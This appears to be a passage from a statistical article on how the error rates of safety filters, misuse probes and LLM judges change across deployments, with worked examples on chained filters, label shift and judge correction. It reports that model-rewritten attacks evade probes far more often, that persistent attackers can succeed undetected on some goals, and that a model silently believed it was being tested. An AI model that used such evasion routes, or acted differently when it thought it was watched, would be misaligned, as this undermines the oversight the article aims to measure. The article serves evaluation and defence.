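The 0.21% appears to come from only three flagged conversations, so the 82% could be from about 59% to 93%. Even the low end is well above 36%. Real traffic is not always harder, though, since the same probe flagged only 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source.

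A reader can correct for a new environment if the developer tested it and reported its error rates separately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports separate rates for different prompt lengths. One standard probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in very long ones. Another missed no attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1% of short ones. A company that expects 30% of attacks to come in very long prompts and the rest in short ones can calculate that the first probe would miss 33% of them. If the company's agents use tools that weren't in the test, it can't do this calculation and has to measure the error rates on its own agents.

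### Filters that work in sequence

Operators often run several safeguards one after another. If the first filter blocks what it flags, the second receives mostly the cases that are hard to detect.

Take 100 harmful prompts, of which 80 are easy to detect and 20 are hard. On its own, the second filter catches all the easy ones and half of the hard ones, for a sensitivity of 0.90. The first filter catches 95% of the easy prompts and 25% of the hard ones:

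| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Blocked by the first filter | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| Received by the second filter | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Caught by the second filter | 4 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Missed by both | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The second filter's sensitivity on the prompts it receives is 11.5/19, or 0.61. As a result, 7.5 harmful prompts get through both filters, whereas multiplying their separate miss rates, 0.19 and 0.10, would predict about two. The second filter also faces a lower base rate. If 1% of all prompts are harmful, only about 0.2% of those that reach the second filter are.

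In other systems, the first filter passes suspicious prompts to the second, and the system blocks only prompts that both flag. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that the two sensitivities then multiply, as do the two false-positive rates, if the filters' errors are independent within each true class. Two filters that each have the example detector's sensitivity of 0.90 and false-positive rate of 0.05 would together have a sensitivity of 0.81 and a false-positive rate of 0.0025. At a 1% base rate, precision would rise from 15% to 77%.

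The filters' errors are unlikely to be independent if the same prompts are difficult for both. Suppose each filter's false-positive rate of 5% again combines a 1% rate on ordinary prompts with a 41% rate on the tenth of benign prompts that are harmless look-alikes. Both filters will flag the same look-alike about 17% of the time, so together they flag 1.7% of benign prompts instead of 0.25%. Precision is then 33%, less than half the value given by the multiplication rule.

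In this arrangement, shared difficulty instead raises the second filter's sensitivity, because most of the harmful prompts that reach it are easy. With the two filters in the table, the second would catch 78.5 of the 81 harmful prompts it received, a sensitivity of 0.97. Its sensitivity can therefore be well above or well below the published 0.90, depending on how the operator connects the filters.

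*Agentic Security* warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. It recommends a second stage from another provider, or one that uses a different kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this. On attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a separate language-model classifier were less closely correlated than those of two language-model classifiers.

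One production system sends about 5.5% of traffic from a probe to a second classifier, then decides using a weighted average of both scores. Error rates measured for either classifier alone don't describe that combined decision. Kramár and colleagues consult a language model only when the probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range, which happens for about 8% of prompts in one version. The language model's error rates are probably higher on these prompts than on all prompts.

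Developers can solve the problem without labelling new cases by running the labelled test set through the whole sequence of filters and publishing error rates for the final decision. Readers can re-weight those rates in the usual way. Outsiders can't calculate the final rates from each filter's separate rates alone.

### Users who learn what gets caught

Re-weighting assumes that the detector has no influence on which harmful prompts people send. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on models whose use changes the data they later receive. For example, the route a navigation app recommends as fastest can become congested because many drivers take it. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) describes a related problem called strategic classification, in which people who know a decision rule change how they present themselves to get the result they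 want.

Users who adapt to a misuse filter mainly lower its sensitivity. People whose harmful prompts get blocked can give up or try something different, so the filter misses a growing share of the harmful prompts that remain. The false-positive rate may hardly change, since most ordinary users have no reason to adapt.

Disguising an attack can make it much harder to detect. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, one probe missed 8.6% of plain attacks and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten. An automated check confirmed that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers. The probe also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. At that false-positive rate and a 1% base rate, a switch from plain to rewritten attacks would lower precision only from 57% to 45% but increase the number of missed attacks fivefold. An operator who reviews only the alerts could easily overlook this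 change. Not every disguise works, since the same probe missed only 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known techniques for evading safeguards.

Attackers can also keep trying. Alfano and colleagues collected 1,282 successful attacks by an automated attacker on their language model and found that their probe would have flagged 93% of them. But for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, it would have missed at least one successful attack, so someone pursuing one of those goals could succeed undetected. The automated attacker received no feedback from the probe, so the detection rate would probably be lower against attackers who can learn from being blocked.

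The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although some systems now take experts longer to defeat. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* described newer tests by the research organisation FAR.AI. Two of the four leading models withstood every attack, and the estimated cost of reliably defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold.

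Once attackers have made a measured sensitivity obsolete, re-weighting to a new base rate cannot correct it. Developers have to keep measuring sensitivity with new attacks. Keeping safeguards secret may slow attackers down, but it also has drawbacks. Anthropic initially hid some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards because visible ones "can be probed, so they have to be robust", according to its explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic later called that decision a mistake and made the safeguards visible.

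Models can also behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found cases where the model believed this but did not mention it. If a model's behavior changes in tests, its error rates have to be measured in real use.

### New thresholds, models and policies

Published error rates can quickly become outdated when a developer changes its safeguards, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately made its classifiers block some requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin was much larger than in any previous launch, so the false-positive rate of an earlier model's safeguards would have greatly underestimated the rate for Fable 5. In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers against new threats.

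According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when Anthropic later cut biology blocks, it revised its written policy to describe harmless uses in more detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. The policy and the classifier changed together, and each change requires a different correction.

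A new threshold is the easiest change to correct for if the developer has published error rates at several thresholds, because a customer who knows which threshold is in use can choose the matching pair of rates. On the deployment data, the probe built by Alfano and colleagues caught 72.7% of harmful conversations and flagged 1.32% of benign ones at its stricter threshold. At a looser threshold, it caught 92.5% and flagged 6.93%. At a 1% base rate, loosening the threshold in this way lowers precision from 36% to 12%.

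A developer who retrains a classifier has to run the test again, but the old labels are still valid if the policy hasn't changed. A new test may also be necessary when the detector stays the same but the model it monitors changes. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies a detector for attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. On ordinary sessions with 13 different models, the detector's false-positive rate was 41.2%. Adding 200 sessions with a fourteenth model lowered the overall rate to 39.3%, which implies that the detector flagged almost none of the new sessions. A customer who switched to or from that model could see a very different number of false alarms.

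A new policy changes which cases count as positive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break a platform's rules, and a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 10 others, so its precision is 90%. If the platform then decides to allow 40 of the 100, and the posts and the filter's decisions stay the same, about 36 of the correct flags become false alarms and precision falls to 54%.

Meta relaxed its content rules in January 2025. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of content that broke its rules was largely unchanged in most areas. One exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, whose prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

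SMEX, a digital rights organisation, calls the prevalence comparison misleading because Meta measured the later figures under the relaxed rules. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so people could be seeing more of the content Meta used to prohibit even if the reported prevalence stays the same. The error rates before and after January 2025 are likewise measured against different definitions of a violation.

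Anyone with the old test cases and the filter's decisions on them can correct the error rates by relabelling the cases under the new policy. The filter doesn't have to run again unless it has changed too. Without the individual cases, a reader can't tell how many moved from one class to the other.

Error rates can also shift soon after a company publishes them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta had mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, and that the number of false positives more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025. If the false-positive rate also doubled and sensitivity stayed the same, the odds that a removal was correct would have halved.

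### Mistakes in the reference labels

Labelling mistakes can make even a perfect detector appear to miss many positives when positives are rare. If labellers wrongly mark 2% of negative cases as positive, the detector's measured sensitivity is 0.98 at a 50% base rate but 0.34 at 1%. At the lower rate, every 10,000 cases include 100 real positives and 198 negatives mislabelled as positive, so the detector flags only 100 of the 298 cases labelled positive.

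An operator who knows the labellers' error rate can correct this. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true base rate of (0.0298 − 0.02)/0.98, or 1%. About a third of the cases labelled positive are real positives, and the detector caught all of them. But when positives are rare, a small mistake in the assumed labelling error rate can change the result substantially. If the operator believed the rate was 1.5% instead of 2%, the same calculation would give a sensitivity of 0.67 instead of 1.

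It also assumes that the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label sections of each conversation as harmful or benign. At the looser setting, their probe flagged 21% of the benign-labelled sections in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.8% of the sections in wholly benign conversations. When they inspected the flagged sections from the conversations that contained harm, many seemed harmful.

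These labels could make the probe's false-positive rate look much too high. Measured by section, the rate was 10.8%, and about 96% of the apparent false alarms came from conversations that also contained harm. If half of the sections behind those false alarms were really harmful, the rate would fall to 5.9%. The researchers did not change the labels or estimate how many were wrong, so 5.9% is only an illustration.

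To correct the rates, an evaluator needs more careful labels for a random sample of cases, including some where the detector and the original label agree. Checking only the disagreements can make a detector look better but never worse, because it leaves out every case where both made the same mistake.

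## Can an LLM judge's error rates be reused for a new model?

When an LLM judge grades another model's answers, the judge is the detector and correct answers are the positive class. The base rate is the graded model's accuracy, which the evaluator wants to find out. The flag rate is the model's raw score, the share of its answers that the judge accepts.

Models differ in accuracy, so using a judge on a new model is like moving a safety filter to a population with a different share of harmful prompts. Measuring the judge's error rates requires expensive human labels. An evaluator could save a lot of labelling by measuring the rates once and reusing them for every later model, but the results would be right only if the rates stayed the same across models.

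### What raw scores get wrong

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. By the flag-rate formula, a model's raw score from this judge is 0.3 + 0.6 × accuracy:

| True accuracy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

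If the model's accuracy is below 0.75, the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects, so the raw score is too high. Above 0.75, the judge wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts, so the score is too low.

The 0.6 is the judge's Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that a judge multiplies every difference between models by its J, so here a real gap of ten points between accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 looks like six. They recommend choosing judges by J because accuracy can favour the wrong one. On 1,000 responses of which 8.3% broke a rule, one of their judges had an accuracy of 0.90 and a J of 0.49. Another had a lower accuracy, 0.85, but its J of 0.61 means it would preserve more of the difference between models. This argument assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for all the models it compares, which Collot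 and colleagues list as a limitation.

### The case for reuse

Under the same assumption, the Rogan-Gladen estimator recovers the true accuracy. For this judge, it subtracts 0.3 from the raw score and divides by 0.6. Lee and colleagues compare it with other ways of using a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. In their simulation, the new model's accuracy is 0.50 and the accuracy in the calibration set varies from 0.25 to 0.75. The formulas give these estimates at the two extremes:

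| Method | What has to be the same in both sets | Estimate if calibration accuracy is 0.25 | Estimate if it is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel out | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the calibration set | Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Raw score minus the judge's average error | Average error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of accepted and of rejected answers that are correct, applied to the new verdicts | Those two shares | 0.32 | 0.66 |
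| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate is right in both cases. The judge's average error and the share of accepted answers that are correct depend on the model's accuracy, just as precision depends on the base rate. They change from model to model even if the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in the calibration set, the 95% interval for the new model's accuracy runs from about 0.41 to 0.59, however many answers the judge grades. If people instead labelled 200 of the new model's answers and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 0.43 to 0.57. Reuse is attractive mainly because the evaluator already has the old labels. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge gives a more precise estimate than using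 the same number of labels to measure accuracy directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least 0.854, which is a J of 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

Lee and colleagues tested their correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated win rates instead of accuracy for six models. For each model, they used a random 10% of the comparisons for calibration, corrected the judge's win rate on the other 90%, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

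This shows that the correction works when the error rates are right, but it doesn't test whether those rates can be reused for a new model. Both parts of each split came from the same model, so the judge's error rates matched apart from sampling error.

### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether judges' error rates can be reused across models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied those rates to both models on the rest, as a company might when comparing a new model with one whose answers it has already labelled.

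These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | |
| Judge's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Raw score | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 |

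Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. Because that interval excludes zero, an evaluator who relied on it would have confidently concluded that Qwen was more accurate, which was wrong.

When two models have the same error rates, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, here −0.127/0.38. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign, so a shared correction always ranks models in the same order as their raw scores. It can undo the shrinking that Collot and colleagues describe, but if the raw ranking is wrong, the corrected ranking is also wrong and shows a larger gap.

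Using separate rates for each model avoided the confident error, but the interval then ran from −0.635 to +0.528, too wide to be useful. A J this low can cause large errors even when rates are not reused. Qwen's corrected accuracy is 14 points too low, although the rates came from Qwen's own answers. The judge accepted about five percentage points fewer of Qwen's test answers than those rates implied, and the correction enlarged that gap by dividing it by J, which was 0.38.

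### Why a stable J is not enough

In biology, an evaluator could have anticipated the problem because the judge's J differed so much between the two models. In maths, the warning signs were weaker. Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate (0.738 and 0.735), yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −0.156 to −0.030. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was higher and differed less between the models, at 0.64 and 0.67. The correction still put Gemma 3 5.7 points behind, and the interval again excluded zero.

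Fiedler derives the error that reuse adds to a new model's estimated accuracy:

error = [accuracy × change in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × change in specificity] / J

Each change is the new model's value minus the old model's, and J is the judge's value for the old model. In maths, both of Mistral Large's rates were 0.06 lower for Gemma than for the old model. The formula gives (0.738 × −0.06 + 0.262 × 0.06)/0.52, or about −5.5 points, which is most of the error in Gemma's estimate.

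The formula also shows that checking J alone is not enough. Suppose the example judge is more lenient with a new model, so that its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.65. J is still 0.6, but the new model's raw score rises by five points at any accuracy, and correcting it with the old error rates gives a score that is 8.3 points too high.

Something similar happened in engineering, another subject Fiedler tested. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. Because the two differences partly cancelled, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity excluded it. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, and the shared correction made it 20.8. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have given a clear warning here,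 and also for Mistral Large in maths, where the interval for the difference in sensitivity excluded zero.

### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

Two small models on one benchmark can't show how common such failures are. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested reuse on 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions that had tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three judges read each proposed fix and decided whether it worked, and the software's own tests supplied the true class. Li corrected each new version's raw score using the judge's error rates on the old version, then compared the result with the old version's true success rate.

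The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases. On average, the estimated improvement was wrong by 3.8 percentage points with raw scores and by 19.5 points with the reused rates. Some of the added error is noise, which the correction amplifies because it divides by the judges' J, typically between 0.19 and 0.38. But in simulations of judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, graded only 87% of the fixes because of an outage. Reusing its error rates raised the average error from 3.5 points to 5.2.

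On the same bugs, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, and Zhou and colleagues also found that judges have more trouble spotting stronger models' errors. This pattern complicates reusing a judge's error rates for a new model, because the judge's false-positive rate rises with the accuracy of the model being judged.

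Suppose an upgrade raises an agent's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60, and the example judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.62 because the remaining mistakes are more convincing. The raw scores are 0.600 and 0.692, about nine points apart, which is close to the true gap of ten. The judge's errors shrink the real improvement, but its extra leniency offsets most of this. Correcting the new score with the old error rates removes the shrinkage but magnifies the effect of the leniency, so the new version's estimated accuracy is 0.653 and the gap appears to be 15 points.

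A judge's error rates can also depend on the habits of the model being judged. Li tested customer-service agents whose written policy told them not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. The agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, while the one running on GPT-4o broke it much less. The benchmark ignores the rule and checks only whether the customer's records end up correct, so it counted 71% of Claude's retail conversations as successes and 62% of GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, and it often cited the rule when rejecting Claude conversations that the benchmark had counted as successes. The judge may have been right about the policy, but its error rates on GPT-4o's conversations could not be used to predict how it would treat Claude's.

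### Prediction-powered inference

If an evaluator can label a random sample of the new model's answers, they can use prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need stable error rates. It measures the judge's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the raw score.

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of a new model's 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them and find 52% correct, while the judge accepts 61% of the same 200. The judge's score is 9 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 60% minus 9 points, or 51%. This estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, because the sample is drawn at random from the same 10,000 answers.

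A refined version called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (raw score on all answers − raw score on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ picks the λ that minimizes the variance, so a judge with a J near zero gets almost no weight. In the example, λ would be about 0.6 and the estimate 51.4%. The usual versions require the evaluator to choose which answers to label without looking at earlier results, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for rankings that lets the choice depend on them.

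The labeled outputs have to come from the model under evaluation. The example judge's score is 10 points too high for a model with 0.50 accuracy and 6 points too low for one with 0.90, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. Subtracting the judge's average error on an old model from a new model's score would therefore give the wrong answer.

Fiedler shows that using an old model's labels in the PPI++ formula is algebraically identical to using the Rogan-Gladen estimate, so it still requires the assumption about error rates. One extra point of accuracy raises the raw score by only J points, so λ has to be 1/J to convert a difference in raw scores into a difference in accuracy. For example, if J is 0.6, the old model's accuracy and raw score are both 0.75, and the new model's raw score is 0.60, the formula gives 0.75 + (0.60 − 0.75)/0.6 = 0.50, which matches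 the Rogan-Gladen estimate in the earlier table.

With labels from the new model, PPI++ is a better choice than Rogan-Gladen. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the plain method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as the plain method. In their simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. On Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 10% of the votes used as labels, the 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen.

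This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration and test answers come from the same population. They leave changes in accuracy between the two to future work. PPI++ makes better use of labels from the new model, but Rogan-Gladen doesn't need them if the judge's error rates stay the same.

PPI++ can't make a poor judge informative. The Chatbot Arena intervals used only 41 to 49 labels each. By the textbook formula, those labels alone would give a width of about 0.24 to 0.26, so the judges didn't reduce the number of labels needed. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. Its interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, just missed the true value.

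The savings are also small when the evaluator compares two versions of an agent, since both tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Li simulated labelling both versions' fixes for 80 bugs. The 95% interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide with the labels alone and 14.2 with PPI++.

### When reuse is defensible

An evaluator must label some of a new model's answers to find out whether the judge's error rates hold for it, and for a single model this cancels the labelling that reuse was meant to save. Suppose the new model's accuracy is 0.50 and the example judge's rates on old models are known exactly. Measuring the error from reuse to within five points takes about 640 labelled answers from the new model, while measuring the model's accuracy that precisely without the judge takes about 384.

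Reuse can reduce the number of labels needed when an evaluator has many similar models to score and has already measured the judge's error rates on several of them. The evaluator should label a random sample of each model's answers to the same kind of questions, with enough correct and incorrect answers to estimate both rates. If the rates differed little among those models, the evaluator can put the largest differences into Fiedler's formula to see how wrong the next model's score might be. If the judge is three points more lenient with the new model, the score will be off by 3.3 points when J is 0.9 and by 10 points when J is 0.3.

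An error of three or four points may be acceptable for a rough statement about one model's accuracy, but it is too large for deciding whether a new version is two points better than the last. That comparison needs labels for both versions on the same tasks. Reusing the judge's error rates is also risky when the new model is stronger than every model with labels, because its mistakes may be harder to spot than any the evaluator has measured.

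Old labels are more useful when the judge changes. The evaluator can run the new judge on answers that people have already labelled and measure its error rates without new human work. This is safer than converting old scores to new ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), conversions based on 40 examples helped modestly for one updated judge and made another's scores less accurate. But as Li points out, the evaluator can't use a fixed set of old answers to find mistakes that the judge makes only on a new model's answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring a judge again whenever the subject, grading rules, response format or model generation changes.

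## What should an evaluation publish, and what should its user check?

Readers need the error rate for each class to re-weight a result. They also need to know which cases the developer tested and how those cases compare with live traffic, so they can judge whether the re-weighted result applies to their own users. A developer who has run a test already has most of this information.

### A minimum report

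The entries below, with invented details, would be enough for the example detector:

| What to publish | Entry for the example detector | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in all four cells | 450 harmful prompts flagged and 50 missed; 25 benign prompts flagged and 475 passed | Calculate any measure and its interval |
| Class definitions and labelling method | Harmful means breaking version 3 of the content policy; two reviewers label each prompt and a third settles disagreements | Check that they would draw the line in the same place |
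| Operating threshold | Flags scores above 0.50, a value the developers chose on separate data | Confirm that their own system uses the same setting |
| Counts at other thresholds | One stricter and one more lenient setting | Predict the effect of changing the setting, and check live flag rates |
| Counts by subclass | Two kinds of harmful prompt and two kinds of benign prompt | Re-weight to their own mix of cases |
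| How the developers sampled cases | Testers wrote the harmful prompts and look-alikes without shared templates; ordinary benign prompts are a random sample of live traffic | Judge how closely the cases resemble their own |
| System version and test date | Detector 2.1, October 2026 | Notice when the results are out of date |

All the counts fit in one small table:

| Kind of prompt | Tested | Flagged, strict setting | Flagged, standard setting | Flagged, lenient setting |
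|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direct request | 400 | 270 | 380 | 392 |
| Harmful, disguised request | 100 | 30 | 70 | 88 |
| Benign, ordinary | 450 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Benign, look-alike | 50 | 5 | 20 | 30 |

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the four basic counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) are enough to calculate accuracy, precision, recall, F1 or any other such measure. A developer who publishes only one of these measures decides which mistakes readers can see.

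A label with high precision, for example, can still miss many cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines an AI label that marks job postings as remote, which researchers then use to study pay. Removing the label's false positives hardly changed the result, but in the groups where remote work was most likely, up to 26% of the postings without the label were remote. Validations of such labels usually report precision, which does not measure these misses.

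The class definitions should also cover what counts as a successful flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* counts a fraud attempt as stopped only if the victim has not yet done what the attacker wanted. An alert that arrives after the money has gone is therefore a miss, so a defence may score lower than in a test that counts every alert.

Many papers leave out the threshold. Godau and colleagues examined 53 papers that used the same medical datasets as their study and found that about three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions. Abbasi and colleagues recommend fixing thresholds without using the test data. If a developer tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best one, the error rates will partly reflect luck. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend stating the mix of negatives behind every precision figure, along with the false-positive rate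 for each kind of negative and the recall for each attack pattern.

### Re-weighting by subclass

With separate results for each subclass, a reader can replace each published error rate with an average that uses the live mix:

sensitivity = Σₖ aₖ × sensitivityₖ

false-positive rate = Σₖ bₖ × false-positive rateₖ

Here aₖ is the share of live harmful prompts that belong to subclass k, and bₖ is the corresponding share of live benign prompts. The reader then puts the two averages into the usual formulas.

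Suppose 60% of live harmful prompts are disguised and 2% of live benign prompts are look-alikes. At the standard setting, sensitivity is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is 0.98 × 0.011 + 0.02 × 0.40, or 1.9%. At a 1% base rate, precision is 0.30 and the detector misses 20 harmful prompts per 10,000 prompts. Re-weighting the overall rates would have given a precision of 0.15 and 10 misses.

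This calculation assumes that error rates stay the same within each subclass but allows the mix of subclasses to change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses a similar assumption in a medical example, where the link between age and disease can change as long as the distribution of symptoms stays the same among people of the same age and disease status. Ordinary label shift would also require the age distribution of sick patients to stay the same.

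The reader needs to know the share of each prompt type among live benign prompts and among live harmful ones. The benign shares are fairly easy to measure, because at a 1% base rate a random sample of 1,000 live prompts contains about 990 benign prompts but only 10 harmful ones. Estimating the share of harmful prompts that are disguised requests to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 harmful prompts, so the reader would have to label over 9,000 randomly sampled prompts.

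Operators who already review their alerts can avoid most of that work. Suppose that 80 true alerts consist of 38 direct requests and 42 disguised ones. Dividing each count by its published sensitivity gives 38/0.95 = 40 direct requests and 42/0.70 = 60 disguised ones, so the live mix is 40% direct and 60% disguised. This estimate relies on the published sensitivities and misses any subclass that the detector never flags.

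Small cells limit how finely a developer can divide the results. The 20 flags among 50 look-alikes could reflect a true rate anywhere from 28% to 54%. This uncertainty matters little if look-alikes are 2% of benign traffic, but if they are 30%, it alone makes the overall false-positive rate uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

Splitting the results can also show that the most important cell has too few errors for a precise estimate. In the example, 98% of live benign prompts are ordinary, but the detector flagged only five ordinary prompts in the test. Their false-positive rate could be from 0.5% to 2.6%, and that uncertainty alone means the precision, estimated at 0.30, could be from about 0.20 to 0.39. The developer could narrow that range by testing more ordinary prompts, but not by dividing the look-alikes into ten topics.

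### A check that needs no labels

Results at two thresholds allow an operator to test the published rates against live traffic. Take another detector, with these results:

| Setting | Published sensitivity | Published false-positive rate | Live flag rate | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.10 | 14% | 5.0% |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.01 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives implied base rates of (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 5% and (0.025 − 0.01)/0.59 ≈ 2.5%. The same traffic cannot have two base rates, so at least one published error rate is wrong for it. If the gap is too large to be chance, the operator can reject the assumption of label shift.

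Chance can produce a gap of this size if the test was small. With 500 harmful and 500 benign test prompts and 10,000 live prompts, the margin of error for the difference between the two estimates is about 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.5-point gap. With 2,000 benign test prompts, the margin falls to about 1.7 points, so the operator can reject the assumption of label shift.

The check doesn't show which rate has changed. The base rate could be 2.5%, with a false-positive rate of 12% instead of 10% at the lenient setting. Or it could be 5%, with a sensitivity of 0.31 instead of 0.60 at the strict setting. An operator would respond differently to the two cases, since the first means more false alarms and the second means many more missed prompts.

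Agreement between the two estimates would not prove that the published rates hold either. Suppose that 5% of live prompts are harmful, but half of those are a new kind that gets the same scores as benign prompts. The flag rates are then 12% at the lenient setting and 2.5% at the strict one, and both imply a base rate of 2.5%. At the lenient setting, the operator would expect 25 missed harmful prompts per 10,000 prompts, but the real number would be 250.

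A formal test by Vaz and colleagues extends this check to the whole range of scores, but has the same limitation. It finds the mix of harmful and benign test scores that best matches the live scores, then uses simulation to check whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. In one of their simulations, negative test scores centre on 0 and positive ones on 2, and 60% of live cases are positive. If the live negative scores also centre on 2, a base rate of 100% fits perfectly, so the test can't detect that the negative scores have shifted.

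Some tests with similar names check for other things. The one by Lipton and colleagues assumes label shift and tests whether the base rate has changed, so it can't check that assumption. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents DetectShift, a set of tests for changes in the class shares, in the inputs and in the relationship between the two. Testing that relationship requires labelled cases from the new population.

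Operators who receive labels gradually can use the method in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026). It tests a proposed correction, such as one based on a regulator's figures, as each labelled case arrives, and operators can check the result at any time without raising the risk of a false conclusion. It can show that the correction is consistent with the new cases, but it doesn't estimate how much the class shares have changed.

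Vaz and colleagues also show how to combine labels from a few live prompts with an estimate from flags or scores, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. For the example detector, the base rate estimated from flags has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Labelling 100 random live prompts gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.1 points, and combining the two reduces it to 0.8. This makes sense only if the published error rates hold for the live prompts, because otherwise the flag-based estimate is biased.

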